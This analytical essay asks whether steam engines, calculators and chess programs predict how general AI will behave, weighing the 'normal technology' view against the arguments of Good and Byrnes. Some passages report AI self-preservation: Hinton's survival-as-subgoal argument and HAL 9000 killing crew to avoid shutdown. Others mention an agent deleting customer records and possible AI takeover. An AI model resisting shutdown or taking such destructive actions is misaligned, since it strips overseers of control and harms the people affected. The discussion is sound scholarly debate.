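# Do Past Machines Predict What General AI Will Do? Engines, Calculators and Chess Programs as Forecasting Evidence

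## What it means to forecast from past machines

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer systems that do things people do by thinking, such as translating text, playing chess or writing a program. Nobody knows how capable such systems will become, and many forecasts about them start from older machines, usually steam engines, calculators and chess programs. Each of these outdid people at something, and none went on to do much else or to pursue ends of its own. An argument from precedent is an inference from how those machines turned out to how AI will turn out.

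In conversation it usually comes as a question: a calculator never wanted anything, so why would this? The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen preferred a different appliance. AI, he wrote in a manifesto that Fortune (2023) quoted, "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". A writer for Mind Matters, a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, put the conclusion flatly ("AI is and will remain a tool") and set AI beside cars, bicycles, fire and electricity. Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

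1. Every machine so far has done the kind of task its makers built it for, and has left people to decide what to do with it.
2. An AI system is a machine.
3. So AI systems will do the tasks people build them for, and leave the decisions to people.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, since the first premise is about past machines and the conclusion is about future ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes Aristotle's account of the missing step, in which the reasoner infers a general rule from one or more known cases and then applies it to the new case. Here the rule is that all machines stay tools. One can treat this rule as something the past cases support or as an unstated premise. If it is an unstated premise, the natural question is what reason there is to believe it besides the past cases.

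In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a computer as a device that follows simple instructions, reads input and memory, and produces output. He holds that such a device has no wants, however complex its behaviour becomes, and that any goal it seems to pursue is a product of its training. Two readers objected in the comments that human brains may also be doing computation, in which case following instructions does not rule out wants. Whoever is right, Fortnow's argument differs from the toaster argument because it rests on how computers work, and it would be just as strong or weak if nobody had ever made a calculator.

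### Tools, general capability and agents

A narrow tool is a machine that does one kind of task while a person chooses the goal and the next step. With a pocket calculator, for example, a person decides which sum is worth doing, presses the keys, and decides what to do with the answer.

General capability is the ability of one system to do many different tasks, including new ones, without being rebuilt for each. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have at least some of it. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak noted that people were already using ChatGPT as a tutor, researcher, writing assistant and coding assistant.

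An agent is a system that receives a goal and chooses and carries out a series of steps towards it. For example, a coding agent told to fix a bug in a program looks for the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests and tries something else if the tests fail.

General capability and agency do not always occur together. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject and then waits for the next one is fairly general but hardly an agent. A chess program is hard to classify under the definitions, because its range is as narrow as a calculator's, yet within a game it chooses each move in pursuit of a win, a goal its programmers fixed. Barak argues more broadly that intelligence and agency evolved together in humans, but that this does not prove they must go together in AI.

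Agency in this sense also doesn't require wanting anything, though the everyday argument conflates the two. The philosopher Maarten Boudry attributes part of the confusion to the word "goal". In *What Does AI Want?* he distinguishes the standing drives of evolved creatures, which come with an urge to stay alive, from the narrow targets that people program into digital systems. One can accept both this distinction and Fortnow's point and still expect a coding agent to take a hundred steps that no person chose. If one of those steps deletes a customer's records, the customer loses them whether or not the agent wanted to delete them.

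Economists call steam power and electricity general-purpose technologies because people came to use them across most of the economy. A technology can be general-purpose in this sense without being generally capable. Each steam engine did one thing, which was to turn the heat of burning fuel into motion, but people found many uses for that motion. They used it to pump water out of mines, turn the machinery in mills, pull trains and drive ships. In a cotton mill, the looms did the weaving, and someone had to design them and connect them to the engine.

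The claim that AI is a general-purpose technology is about how widely people will use it, and it could be true even if every AI product did a single job. Emily Bender, a linguist, thinks that the term AI has never referred to one coherent set of technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) she lists systems that predict the shapes of proteins, choose chess moves, translate, recommend products and generate text, and says that lumping them together is part of the marketing. If AI is as she describes, it could spread through an economy as steam did without any one system being generally capable. The comparison at Mind Matters between AI and electricity, which was never a single machine, therefore leaves open how general any particular system is.

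### Three predictions from one precedent

People use past machines to support at least three kinds of prediction: how much a machine will be able to do, whether it will act on its own, and how fast it will change society. A precedent can be good evidence for one of these and poor evidence for another.

Steam power, for example, has a long and well-documented history that is directly relevant to how quickly a society adopts a new source of power. But forecasters can learn almost nothing from it about whether a machine will act on its own, because a steam engine had no part that could choose between jobs.

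The electronic computer is a more instructive case, because its history supports different forecasts depending on the question. Barak recalls that "computer" was once the job title of a person who did calculations, and that engineers named the machine after the worker it would replace. The first electronic computers date from the 1940s, but NASA still needed human computers until the 1960s. Those two decades are fair evidence for someone who expects AI to change society slowly. The computer is weaker evidence that AI will stay within the tasks it was first meant for, since scientific calculation is now a small part of what people do with computers. The record differs again on whether machines act without direction, because for most of that history computers ran the programs that people wrote and started.

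Barak is suspicious of any article whose message is that AI is just like some earlier thing. He thinks that at most one can usually defend a statement of the form "This aspect of AI is like X". That seems right, and it means that anyone who cites a precedent has to say which aspect of AI it resembles.

### The outside view

Research on how people plan offers a respectable argument for trusting past cases over one's own analysis. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, tells the founding story. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to complete a draft. The answers ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a curriculum expert on the team how similar groups had fared from the same stage. The expert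 said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated this team, if anything, slightly below average compared with those groups. The team carried on anyway and finished some eight years later.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes the early estimates as closer to a best case than a realistic one, an error he calls the planning fallacy. He and his collaborator Amos Tversky named the two ways of forecasting seen in this episode. Forecasters who take the inside view reason from the details of the case at hand, such as its parts and planned steps. The outside view means setting those details aside and using the record of similar cases. Those cases are the reference class, here the earlier curriculum teams. The base rate is the share of the reference class that had a given outcome, so the base rate of giving up was about 40%.

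Planners have since made the method routine. In its simplest form, as Jason Collins explains in *The outside view*, the forecast is the average for the class. If comparable projects ran over budget by some proportion on average, planners expect the new one to do the same. They used reference classes this way for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail line.

Arguments about AI often take the inside view. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that an intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will work out that it has to survive to reach the goals people gave it, and so will seek survival even though nobody asked it to. His reasoning uses no past cases. A reader who distrusts long chains of inference may well prefer to forecast from past machines such as the calculator.

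But does the calculator supply an outside view in Kahneman's sense? His expert knew a number of teams, all of them doing much what his own team was doing, and he could say how each had ended. The everyday argument has nothing like this. It offers an enormous number of machines and no agents among them, but a million pocket calculators are one design repeated a million times and hardly count as a million cases. Nor do a toaster and a language model resemble each other as two curriculum teams do. They are both machines that run on electricity, and the list does not go on for long. (Which class one ought to choose instead is a hard problem in its own right.)

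The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained about this sort of borrowing in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He had collected the things he heard people call the outside view, and reference classes were only one entry on the list. Others were:

- extending a trend;
- averaging the results of several methods;
- correcting for a bias, by an amount chosen by feel;
- deferring to experts or to the crowd;
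- a prior probability that might rest on nothing except intuition;
- the "anti-weirdness heuristic", which is to mark an idea down because it sounds like science fiction.

One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both this list and his companion list for the inside view. His rough impression was that only a fifth of the uses of the term he came across involved reference classes, yet the rest benefited from the reputation that reference classes had earned in forecasting research. He wanted people to drop the term and say which method they meant.

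Some readers thought this went too far. One replied that people misuse plenty of good concepts and that the cure is to ask what they mean. Another kept both terms because they mark a real difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. Both replies are reasonable, but neither justifies the habit Kokotajlo objected to. His list also covers the everyday argument from calculators. He writes that an analogy is like a reference class with lower standards, since there may be only one or a few cases and the similarities may be weaker. A reference class needs many cases, a close similarity between them and the new one, and a count of how they turned out. The calculator argument doesn't meet that standard, so it is an analogy. If the speaker really means that machines that want things belong in films, it is what the list calls the anti-weirdness heuristic.

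### What makes an analogy a good one

Analogies can support sound inferences. Galileo correctly inferred mountains on the moon from the way sunlight strikes mountains on Earth. Philosophers have tried to say what separates inferences like his from bad ones, and counting similarities does not work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a deliberately silly example. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans shares its logical properties with "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

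Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, offered a better approach in 1966. She set out an analogy as a table with a column for each of the two things being compared. The rows show their similarities, such as that a calculator and a language model both run on circuits and were both built by people. Each column shows how one thing's own properties are connected. Hesse's main requirement was that the shared properties be causally related to the property one wants to carry over from the first thing to the second. She also required some observable likeness between the two, and that the second not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the first. For instance, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, and on her account that analogy stopped being acceptable when they found that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

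Her demand for a causal link is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and smell. He predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attract electricity. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this attraction, but the correlation was strong enough to justify an experiment, which is all he asked for ("Let the experiment be made").

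Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows Franklin's argument. It requires a clear connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the outcome. It also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference preventing it. For predictions about machines, the connection will nearly always be causal, so the test is to find out what made the old machine turn out as it did and then check whether the new machine has that feature.

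The calculator is almost worthless as evidence about how much AI will be able to do, but it is better evidence about whether AI will act on its own. It stayed with arithmetic because engineers gave it circuits for nothing else. A language model picks up translation, coding and much else from training on a vast body of text, so whatever limits its range is not what limited the calculator's. A calculator also sits idle until someone presses a key, and Boudry says something very similar of language models, which, if asked nothing, will "just sit there impassively until the end of time". The comparison holds for a chatbot, but it weakens once someone gives the same model a goal and a program that keeps prompting it for the next step, because then no person has to prompt it each time.

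The same test shows why adding more appliances to the list would not settle the disagreement over whether AI would try to preserve itself. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun trace the survival instinct to evolution, which AI never went through. Hinton thinks a goal and the ability to set subgoals would be enough to produce the same behaviour. Toasters neither evolved nor set subgoals, so both views predict that they won't try to preserve themselves.

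## The view that AI will remain a tool, as earlier machines did

The most developed version of this view compares AI to electricity and the internet rather than to toasters or calculators. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". It argues against seeing AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at nearly everything. Two weeks earlier, Kokotajlo and others had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. A year later, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson used Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to pose what he called the fundamental question about AI, whether it is normal.

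Narayanan and Kapoor offer their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The prescription sets their thesis apart from the everyday argument, which compares AI to machines such as toasters that nobody has to work to keep under control. They think that people and institutions shape how a technology turns out, so in their view AI stays a tool partly because people work to keep it one.

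Proponents of this view assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for well-established patterns to hold, unless specific evidence points the other way. The main pattern is the slow spread of new technology through a society, which historians and economists have studied in many cases. Those cases are a much better reference class than the calculator, at least for questions about speed.

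### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes that are often confused in news about AI. Invention is developing new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is developing products that use those methods. Diffusion is the spread of those products, which begins when individuals adopt them and continues as organisations change to suit them. In a legal example from a reviewer for the law journal Jotwell, creating the next language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion.

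In Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, diffusion has two parts, and something limits the speed of every stage:

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | The gap between doing a task sometimes and doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning curves, safety |
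| Adaptation | Software tailored closely to each user | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The historical model for the last row is the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged buildings and work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform economies too.

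Narayanan's slides cite two figures as evidence that the pattern is already repeating. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users turned to them on a given day. These figures are all more than a year old and AI use has grown since, so they are better evidence that use lags behind access than of how far AI has spread now.

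Narayanan and Kapoor had blamed a cognitive bias for the feeling that AI is arriving faster than the internet did, but in the guide they say they were wrong. People came to the internet gradually in the 1990s, as computers got cheaper and connections got faster, and many had practised at work before they bought anything. But a new AI capability reaches everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor still think instant access speeds up diffusion only slightly, because people and organisations take as long as ever to change their habits.

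All this supports a prediction about how fast AI will change society, but it is much weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do unless one further argument holds. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra summarises that argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its developers can correct it. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. If that is right, slow adoption also holds back capability in work where practice on a computer is no substitute for the real thing. The effect should be much smaller in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check many of the answers.

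### The ladder of generality

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a "ladder of generality" to answer an obvious objection to comparing AI with earlier machines, which is that AI is general and they were not. On each rung, getting a computer to do a new task takes less effort than on the rung below. A single job, such as sorting a company's mail into orders and complaints, can illustrate the upper rungs.

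1. **Special-purpose machines.** Engineers build the hardware for one job. A simple calculator belongs here.
2. **Programmable computers.** The same hardware can do many jobs, but someone has to set it up for each. Tim O'Reilly recalls in *The End of Programming as We Know It* that the first programmers connected physical circuits for every calculation.
3. **Stored-program computers.** The instructions sit in the computer's memory, so changing the job means loading a different program. Programmers at first entered instructions bit by bit with switches, and later wrote them in languages such as Fortran.
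4. **Machine learning.** The programmer no longer works out the rules. For the mail, he or she collects letters that people have already sorted, and the computer fits a rule to them.
5. **Deep learning.** Earlier methods often needed a person to choose which features of a letter to measure, such as how often the word "refund" appears. Neural networks with many layers pick out useful features during training.
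6. **Pretrained models.** A developer trains one model on a vast body of general text. Adapting it to the mail then takes far fewer sorted letters.
7. **Instruction-tuned models.** Further training makes the model follow requests in ordinary language. The user asks it to sort the mail and may not need to supply any examples.

On this view, computers have been getting more general since the first ones were built, and today's models are a further step. People kept control of computers at every earlier step. O'Reilly similarly argues that programmers' work has changed completely several times without disappearing. He thinks AI is ending programming "as we know it today", and that this kind of ending has happened before.

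The ladder is a good reply to the claim that generality is new, but it also undermines the first premise of the everyday argument, that every machine so far has done only the kind of task its makers built it for. The programmable computer broke that pattern about eighty years ago. Someone who accepts the ladder can't also cite the calculator as a reason to expect AI to stay narrow, because the calculator is the first rung that computers moved past.

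The ladder is weaker evidence about control. It measures how little a person has to do to set a computer a new task, not how much the computer then does before it comes back to the person. An instruction-tuned model that answers one question and stops is already on the top rung. The lower rungs also contain few agents to learn from.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to soon reach the point where one system can do everything without further development. They accept that the development effort needed has fallen sharply in some areas. AlphaZero, for example, learned to play chess better than any human from little more than a description of the game. They say this has not happened with self-driving cars, because developers could not simulate the road well enough and mistakes on it have serious consequences.

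### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing an AI system with a person working unaided, a comparison from which fears about superintelligence often start. They think what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and people have gained most of their power from tools. The New York Times's Ezra Klein Show (2026) titled its interview with Narayanan *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

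Scott Alexander, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, objected that human intelligence evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that he misunderstands what they mean by human ability. Modern forecasters have much the same brains as people on the savanna did, but they can predict elections because they have polls, statistics and training. Narayanan and Kapoor think human intelligence is special because of "our (contingent) mastery of our tools including AI", so they would compare an AI system with a person or team that also has AI.

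On this view, AI will far outperform people only where human limitations matter a great deal even with good tools. Narayanan lists three kinds of limit in his slides and concludes from them that "most tasks aren't like chess." In chess the limit is computation, so a machine that examines more positions gains a decisive advantage, and the best programs eventually stopped needing a human partner. In medical research the limit is missing knowledge, which presumably has to come from experiments however fast one thinks. In writing, his example of the third kind, the limit is intrinsic to the task.

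Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They suspected that skilled human forecasters were already close to the irreducible error, which no amount of extra computation could remove given the available data.

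The claim that AI will not surpass people who use AI is true almost by definition, because someone who has an AI system can always do at least as well as the system by accepting whatever it proposes. The claim would hold even if the people contributed nothing. Comparing AI with people who use it is therefore useful only where the people add something, and one has to check that task by task.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a version of this problem. If a person must approve every action an AI system takes, they write, either the approval becomes a rubber stamp or a competitor with a less safe system wins. They favor other forms of control, such as monitoring a system, limiting what it can access and building in ways to stop it. In their guide, they say that controlling AI in these ways, without first working out how to give it the right aims, "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

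Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution. Most work before it was manual, and afterwards a growing share consisted of operating and monitoring machines. They expect a similar change with AI, in which much of people's work becomes specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. This part of their case supports the prediction that AI may take many steps without a person, but that people will supervise it and set the limits. The factory is reasonable evidence that people take on supervisory work when machines need it, but weaker evidence about whether people can supervise a system that produces work faster than they can read it.

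### What they do not claim

The word "normal" has caused confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that they mean by it that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They would ideally have called the essay simply "AI as Technology". In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) compared AI's likely effects to those of the Industrial Revolution and denied that "normal" means like "a hammer or a toothbrush".

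"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't predict that AI will stop improving. In a later guide to the paper, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize readers who adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing in 2025. They expect AI to affect society slowly even if its capabilities advance quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. The advantage is that their view doesn't shift with each product release. But it is compatible with almost any level of future AI capability, so it offers little help to someone trying to predict how capable AI will become.

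"AI as Normal Technology" also limits how far ahead it forecasts. It describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's and says plainly that what follows is unknown. It draws the reason for this limit from the past. At the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

Their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI and the better AI continues it, has changed in emphasis. In the 2025 guide they held that their framework applied even to self-improving AI, because many of the limits on AI's power lie in laws, organisations and the need for real-world testing, which a better design does not remove. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement succeeded. By July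 2026 Narayanan had moved the qualification into the first claim of his talk, that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He added that he wasn't very worried about it, since no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

That concession is sensible, but it means the past cases support only a conditional prediction. Whether the condition holds depends on what AI systems can do, which nobody can infer from the history of electricity.

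Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the condition more attention in the November 2026 restatement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation, STABL, whose work includes measuring progress towards self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they accept that AI has made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check. But they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones, and in their first tests AI agents could not yet carry out open-ended AI research. They still think that how fast society changes will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on progress in capabilities. They also criticise people who point to bottlenecks without asking whether they could be eased. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they want to know whether the trials could be faster.

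A month earlier, in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the Stanford economist Gabriel Unger and Narayanan had made more detailed recommendations. They argue that AI, "like any technology", can develop in different directions, and that full automation is only one of them. They want more research on AI that works alongside people, and propose a "white box agent" that shows its sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that a person can step in. To explain why this matters, they imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to produce finished programs that no engineer could read. They think engineers there would experience AI as a replacement. In reality, agents write source code that engineers can inspect and change.

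They say themselves, though, that theirs is a minority position and that the dominant programme in Silicon Valley aims almost entirely at automating human labour. If AI stays a tool only when people choose to build it that way, the fact that earlier machines stayed tools is weak evidence that AI will. A forecaster would also need to know who is making that choice now and what they are choosing.

### Simpler versions

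Jerry Kaplan's *Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, a 2017 essay in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, is closer to the everyday argument. Kaplan presents AI as "a natural continuation of longstanding efforts to automate tasks" that go back at least to the Industrial Revolution. Human calculators once did the arithmetic now done by devices that companies give away at trade shows. Many artists worked on animating Cinderella's hair, while computer graphics produced Rapunzel's. In each case the machine used a method quite unlike the human one, and Kaplan concludes that a machine isn't intelligent just because it does a task that people use intelligence to do. He also responds to the worry that robots might take over by writing that there is no "they".

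Kaplan's examples mostly support the prediction that machines will keep taking over tasks one at a time. He recognized that machine-learning methods applied to seemingly unrelated tasks, such as trading shares and predicting epidemics. He attributed this to the large collection of digital examples available for each task. That explanation was reasonable in 2017, when developers typically trained a separate system for each task. It gives less reason to expect machines to stay specialized now that one language model can translate, write programs and answer legal questions.

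Kaplan's position on whether machines will act on their own is milder than his slogan. He expects "increasingly autonomous" machines and wants them to pass certification exams and to enter a safe mode when they leave the conditions their designers planned for. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 kills crew members to avoid being switched off, and Kaplan blames designers who failed to rank its goals properly. His explanation counts against the idea that machines turn on people by nature, but it gives no reason to think designers will always get the ranking right.

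The computer scientist Jaron Lanier put the view briefly in a 2023 essay for The New Yorker, where he wrote that the most pragmatic position is to think of AI as "a tool, not a creature". He worried that people who mythologise the technology will operate it badly. His recommendation concerns whether AI acts on its own, but it is advice on how to regard AI, and he allowed that people could still do themselves great harm with it. Lanier also regards a language model as a form of collaboration among the many people whose writing went into it.

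In *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi use social institutions as precedents, comparing language models with bureaucracies, markets and democracy, all of which organise what many people know and want. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an earlier article they wrote with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, distinguishes social technologies from the agents who use them. Humans and other animals act on a changing world, revise their understanding of it and "design novel goals", and social technologies depend on those abilities. This supports a prediction that goals will keep coming from people. A coding agent is hard to classify under this distinction, because it sets its own intermediate targets while pursuing a goal someone gave it.

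## The view that general agents fall outside the record of past machines

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, described a machine that he thought would differ from every earlier one. He called it ultraintelligent. In the passages that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces, he defines such a machine as one that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", even the cleverest. His argument then takes a few short steps:

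1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Machines had helped to make machines long before 1965. A lathe can cut the parts for another lathe, but a person has to design the new lathe and decide why it is worth making. Good's machine would do that work too. Lathes, however many there are, are no evidence against his argument for an intelligence explosion, because it depends on a machine's ability to design other machines, which no lathe has.

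Good's argument is a deduction from his definition of the machine as better than people at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would be better at that too, but this doesn't show that anyone can build one. Good also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong, because the series of improvements could level off if each is harder to find than the last. He thought it "more probable than not" that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, and he was wrong. That is a reason to distrust his sense of how hard the machine would be to build, but it leaves open what would happen if somebody built it.

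### Labour, capital and a machine that could be either

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a newer version of the argument, addressed to economists. Economists traditionally divide the inputs to production into labour, which is people's work, and capital, which includes machines and buildings. Byrnes thinks this division rests on a hidden assumption. Until now, people have directed everything classed as capital. An injection-moulding machine presses out plastic parts, but it doesn't learn another trade, start a company or take charge of the other machines. Economists who class AI as capital tend to assume that it won't do these things either.

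In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), Byrnes defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do on its own what ambitious adults do. It could found and run companies, do research, learn new skills, and operate an unfamiliar robot after a few hours of practice. The definition is demanding because it requires both general capability and agency.

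Byrnes then takes three principles that economists hold on the strength of plentiful historical data:

- **No "lump of labour".** When the population grows, people find new productive things to do, so labour keeps its value in the long run.
- **Experience curves.** When demand for a product grows, manufacturers make more of it and get better at making it, so its price eventually falls.
- **No explosive growth.** The world economy does not go on growing by much more than 100% a year.

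He asks what would happen to the price of the chips, electricity and robots that make up AGI. The price should stay high if AGI is like labour, because there will always be more valuable work for it to do, but should fall if AGI is like a product.

Byrnes compares this with socks. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, the price would jump, manufacturers would build more factories, and in time the price would return to about where it started. With AGI the process has no such resting point. While the price is high, manufacturers profit by making more AGI, which pushes the price down. While it is low, AGI that can run a business profits by finding new uses for cheap AGI, which pushes the price up. Supply and demand both keep growing, and so does the economy, far faster than the third principle allows. (Byrnes assumes free markets, the rule of law and no takeover by AI, and says he finds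 these assumptions highly dubious.)

This is the best part of his case because he argues from the past. He takes three well-supported lessons from the economic record and shows that they can't all hold for AGI. They never conflicted before because nothing was both a worker and a manufactured product. Anyone who forecasts from that record therefore has to give up part of it, and the record doesn't show which part. But the argument only works for a machine that can do essentially everything a capable adult can. If people still had to do some essential part of the work, the supply of people would limit growth.

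Byrnes's own comparison is with a growing population. A few thousand early humans became eight billion people, and each generation found new things to make and do. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he points out that these eight billion people have more or less one brain design among them. That design invented farming, science and rockets, though it evolved for none of them. He contrasts three expectations about putting AI to work in a new field such as industrial design:

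| Who expects it | Who fits the AI to the new task |
|---|---|
| Economists, and others who see AI as a normal technology | People, through a lot of research and development |
| Those who expect language models to become AGI | Other AI systems |
| Byrnes | Nobody, because the AI learns the job as a person would |

Each rung of Narayanan and Kapoor's ladder of generality reduces the work of adapting a computer to a task. The last row goes beyond the ladder, since Byrnes thinks this work could become unnecessary.

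He does not think language models will reach AGI. In 2025 he expected AGI to come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one the human brain uses, probably in 5 to 25 years. His argument is about that future kind of AI, so one could accept it and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about all the AI products people use now.

He also concedes that the record of past technologies is evidence against his view here, because technologies with huge profit potential rarely advance through a sudden leap that someone could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He added the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still open despite a million-dollar prize, to show that a solution can exist for a long time before anyone finds it.

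### Objections from Byrnes's readers

Some economists in the online discussion of these arguments agreed with Byrnes. One said that colleagues assumed, without debating it, that AI would always be a tool that people use. Other readers criticized the economics.

One reader of *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* asked what "high" and "low" prices were relative to. A chip's price could stay close to the value of the work it does and still shrink as a share of the whole economy. The first two principles would then not conflict, but the economy would have to grow much faster than the value of one chip's work, which would make the third principle harder to defend.

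Another objection was that chips and electricity would run short. Byrnes replied that people or AGIs would redesign products around any scarce part, and that brains show human-level computing needs nothing rarer than sugar, water and oxygen. The reader thought such a redesign would require many steps in sequence. This seems a good reason to expect slower growth at first, but not to expect AGI to behave like earlier capital.

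The same reader doubted that the word "capital" had misled anyone, and thought economists don't discuss AI that starts companies or seizes power because they don't expect AI to be able or inclined to do so. Byrnes answered that he doesn't object to economists who accept that AGI would have enormous consequences but doubt that anyone will build it soon. He objects to those who have never considered it. This answer makes his argument conditional, like Good's. It describes what would follow if a machine could do these things, and the economists doubt that this condition will be met.

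The most useful exchange was about who would buy things. A reader pointed out that people want things for their own sake, while a company's machines consume only in order to produce. Byrnes replied that an economy can run on ambitious projects as well as on films and cars, and gave the example of Jeff Bezos, who spends a large part of his Amazon fortune on rockets. An AI could pursue a cure for cancer in the same way, whether or not its programmer chose the project. But the reader wanted an argument that AI would make spending decisions independently of its owners. If it didn't, its profits would belong to them, and ordinary economics would be enough to explain the situation. Byrnes thought this was a matter of accounting. National accounts might treat food given to slaves as a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor, and food bought by free workers as consumption, but the classification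 wouldn't change how much anyone ate.

Byrnes is right that growth could be explosive either way, but the reader had found a gap in the comparison with a population. Human populations multiply and learn new trades, and their members also decide for themselves what to do. A billion AGIs might multiply and learn new trades entirely at their owners' direction. They would then be like a population in how much they could do and how fast they could grow, but like capital, they would still be under their owners' control. Byrnes does expect AI to take over, but the argument about prices doesn't show that it would.

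### Adoption without an institution

Byrnes's argument is about machines that don't exist yet. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks today's language models already break the pattern of earlier software in how easily people can start using them.

Narayanan and Kapoor cited a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They took this as evidence that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes work. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) answers that the program belongs to an older generation of software. To use it, a hospital's medical director had to consult everyone affected, pay the developer millions of dollars, hire experts to connect it to the hospital's systems and send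 doctors on training courses. By contrast, a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing. One member of the group, a doctor, reports doing this regularly.

The group collected figures to show how common professional use of AI had become. In one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in another the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group's explanation is that AI is "so general, and so similar (in some ways) to humans" that using it is much like consulting an assistant, as lawyers already do when they ask a paralegal a question. The group also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, even though the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted.

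The contrast with the sepsis program is persuasive about individuals. It also supports a claim about capability, because so many professions could adopt the same product only because it could do something useful for each of them. It is weaker evidence that organisations will change quickly. A doctor can consult a chatbot between patients while the hospital works exactly as before, much as a factory owner could replace a steam engine with an electric motor without changing the building. And because the doctor chooses what to ask and what to do with the answer, a forecaster can learn almost nothing about agents from this use.

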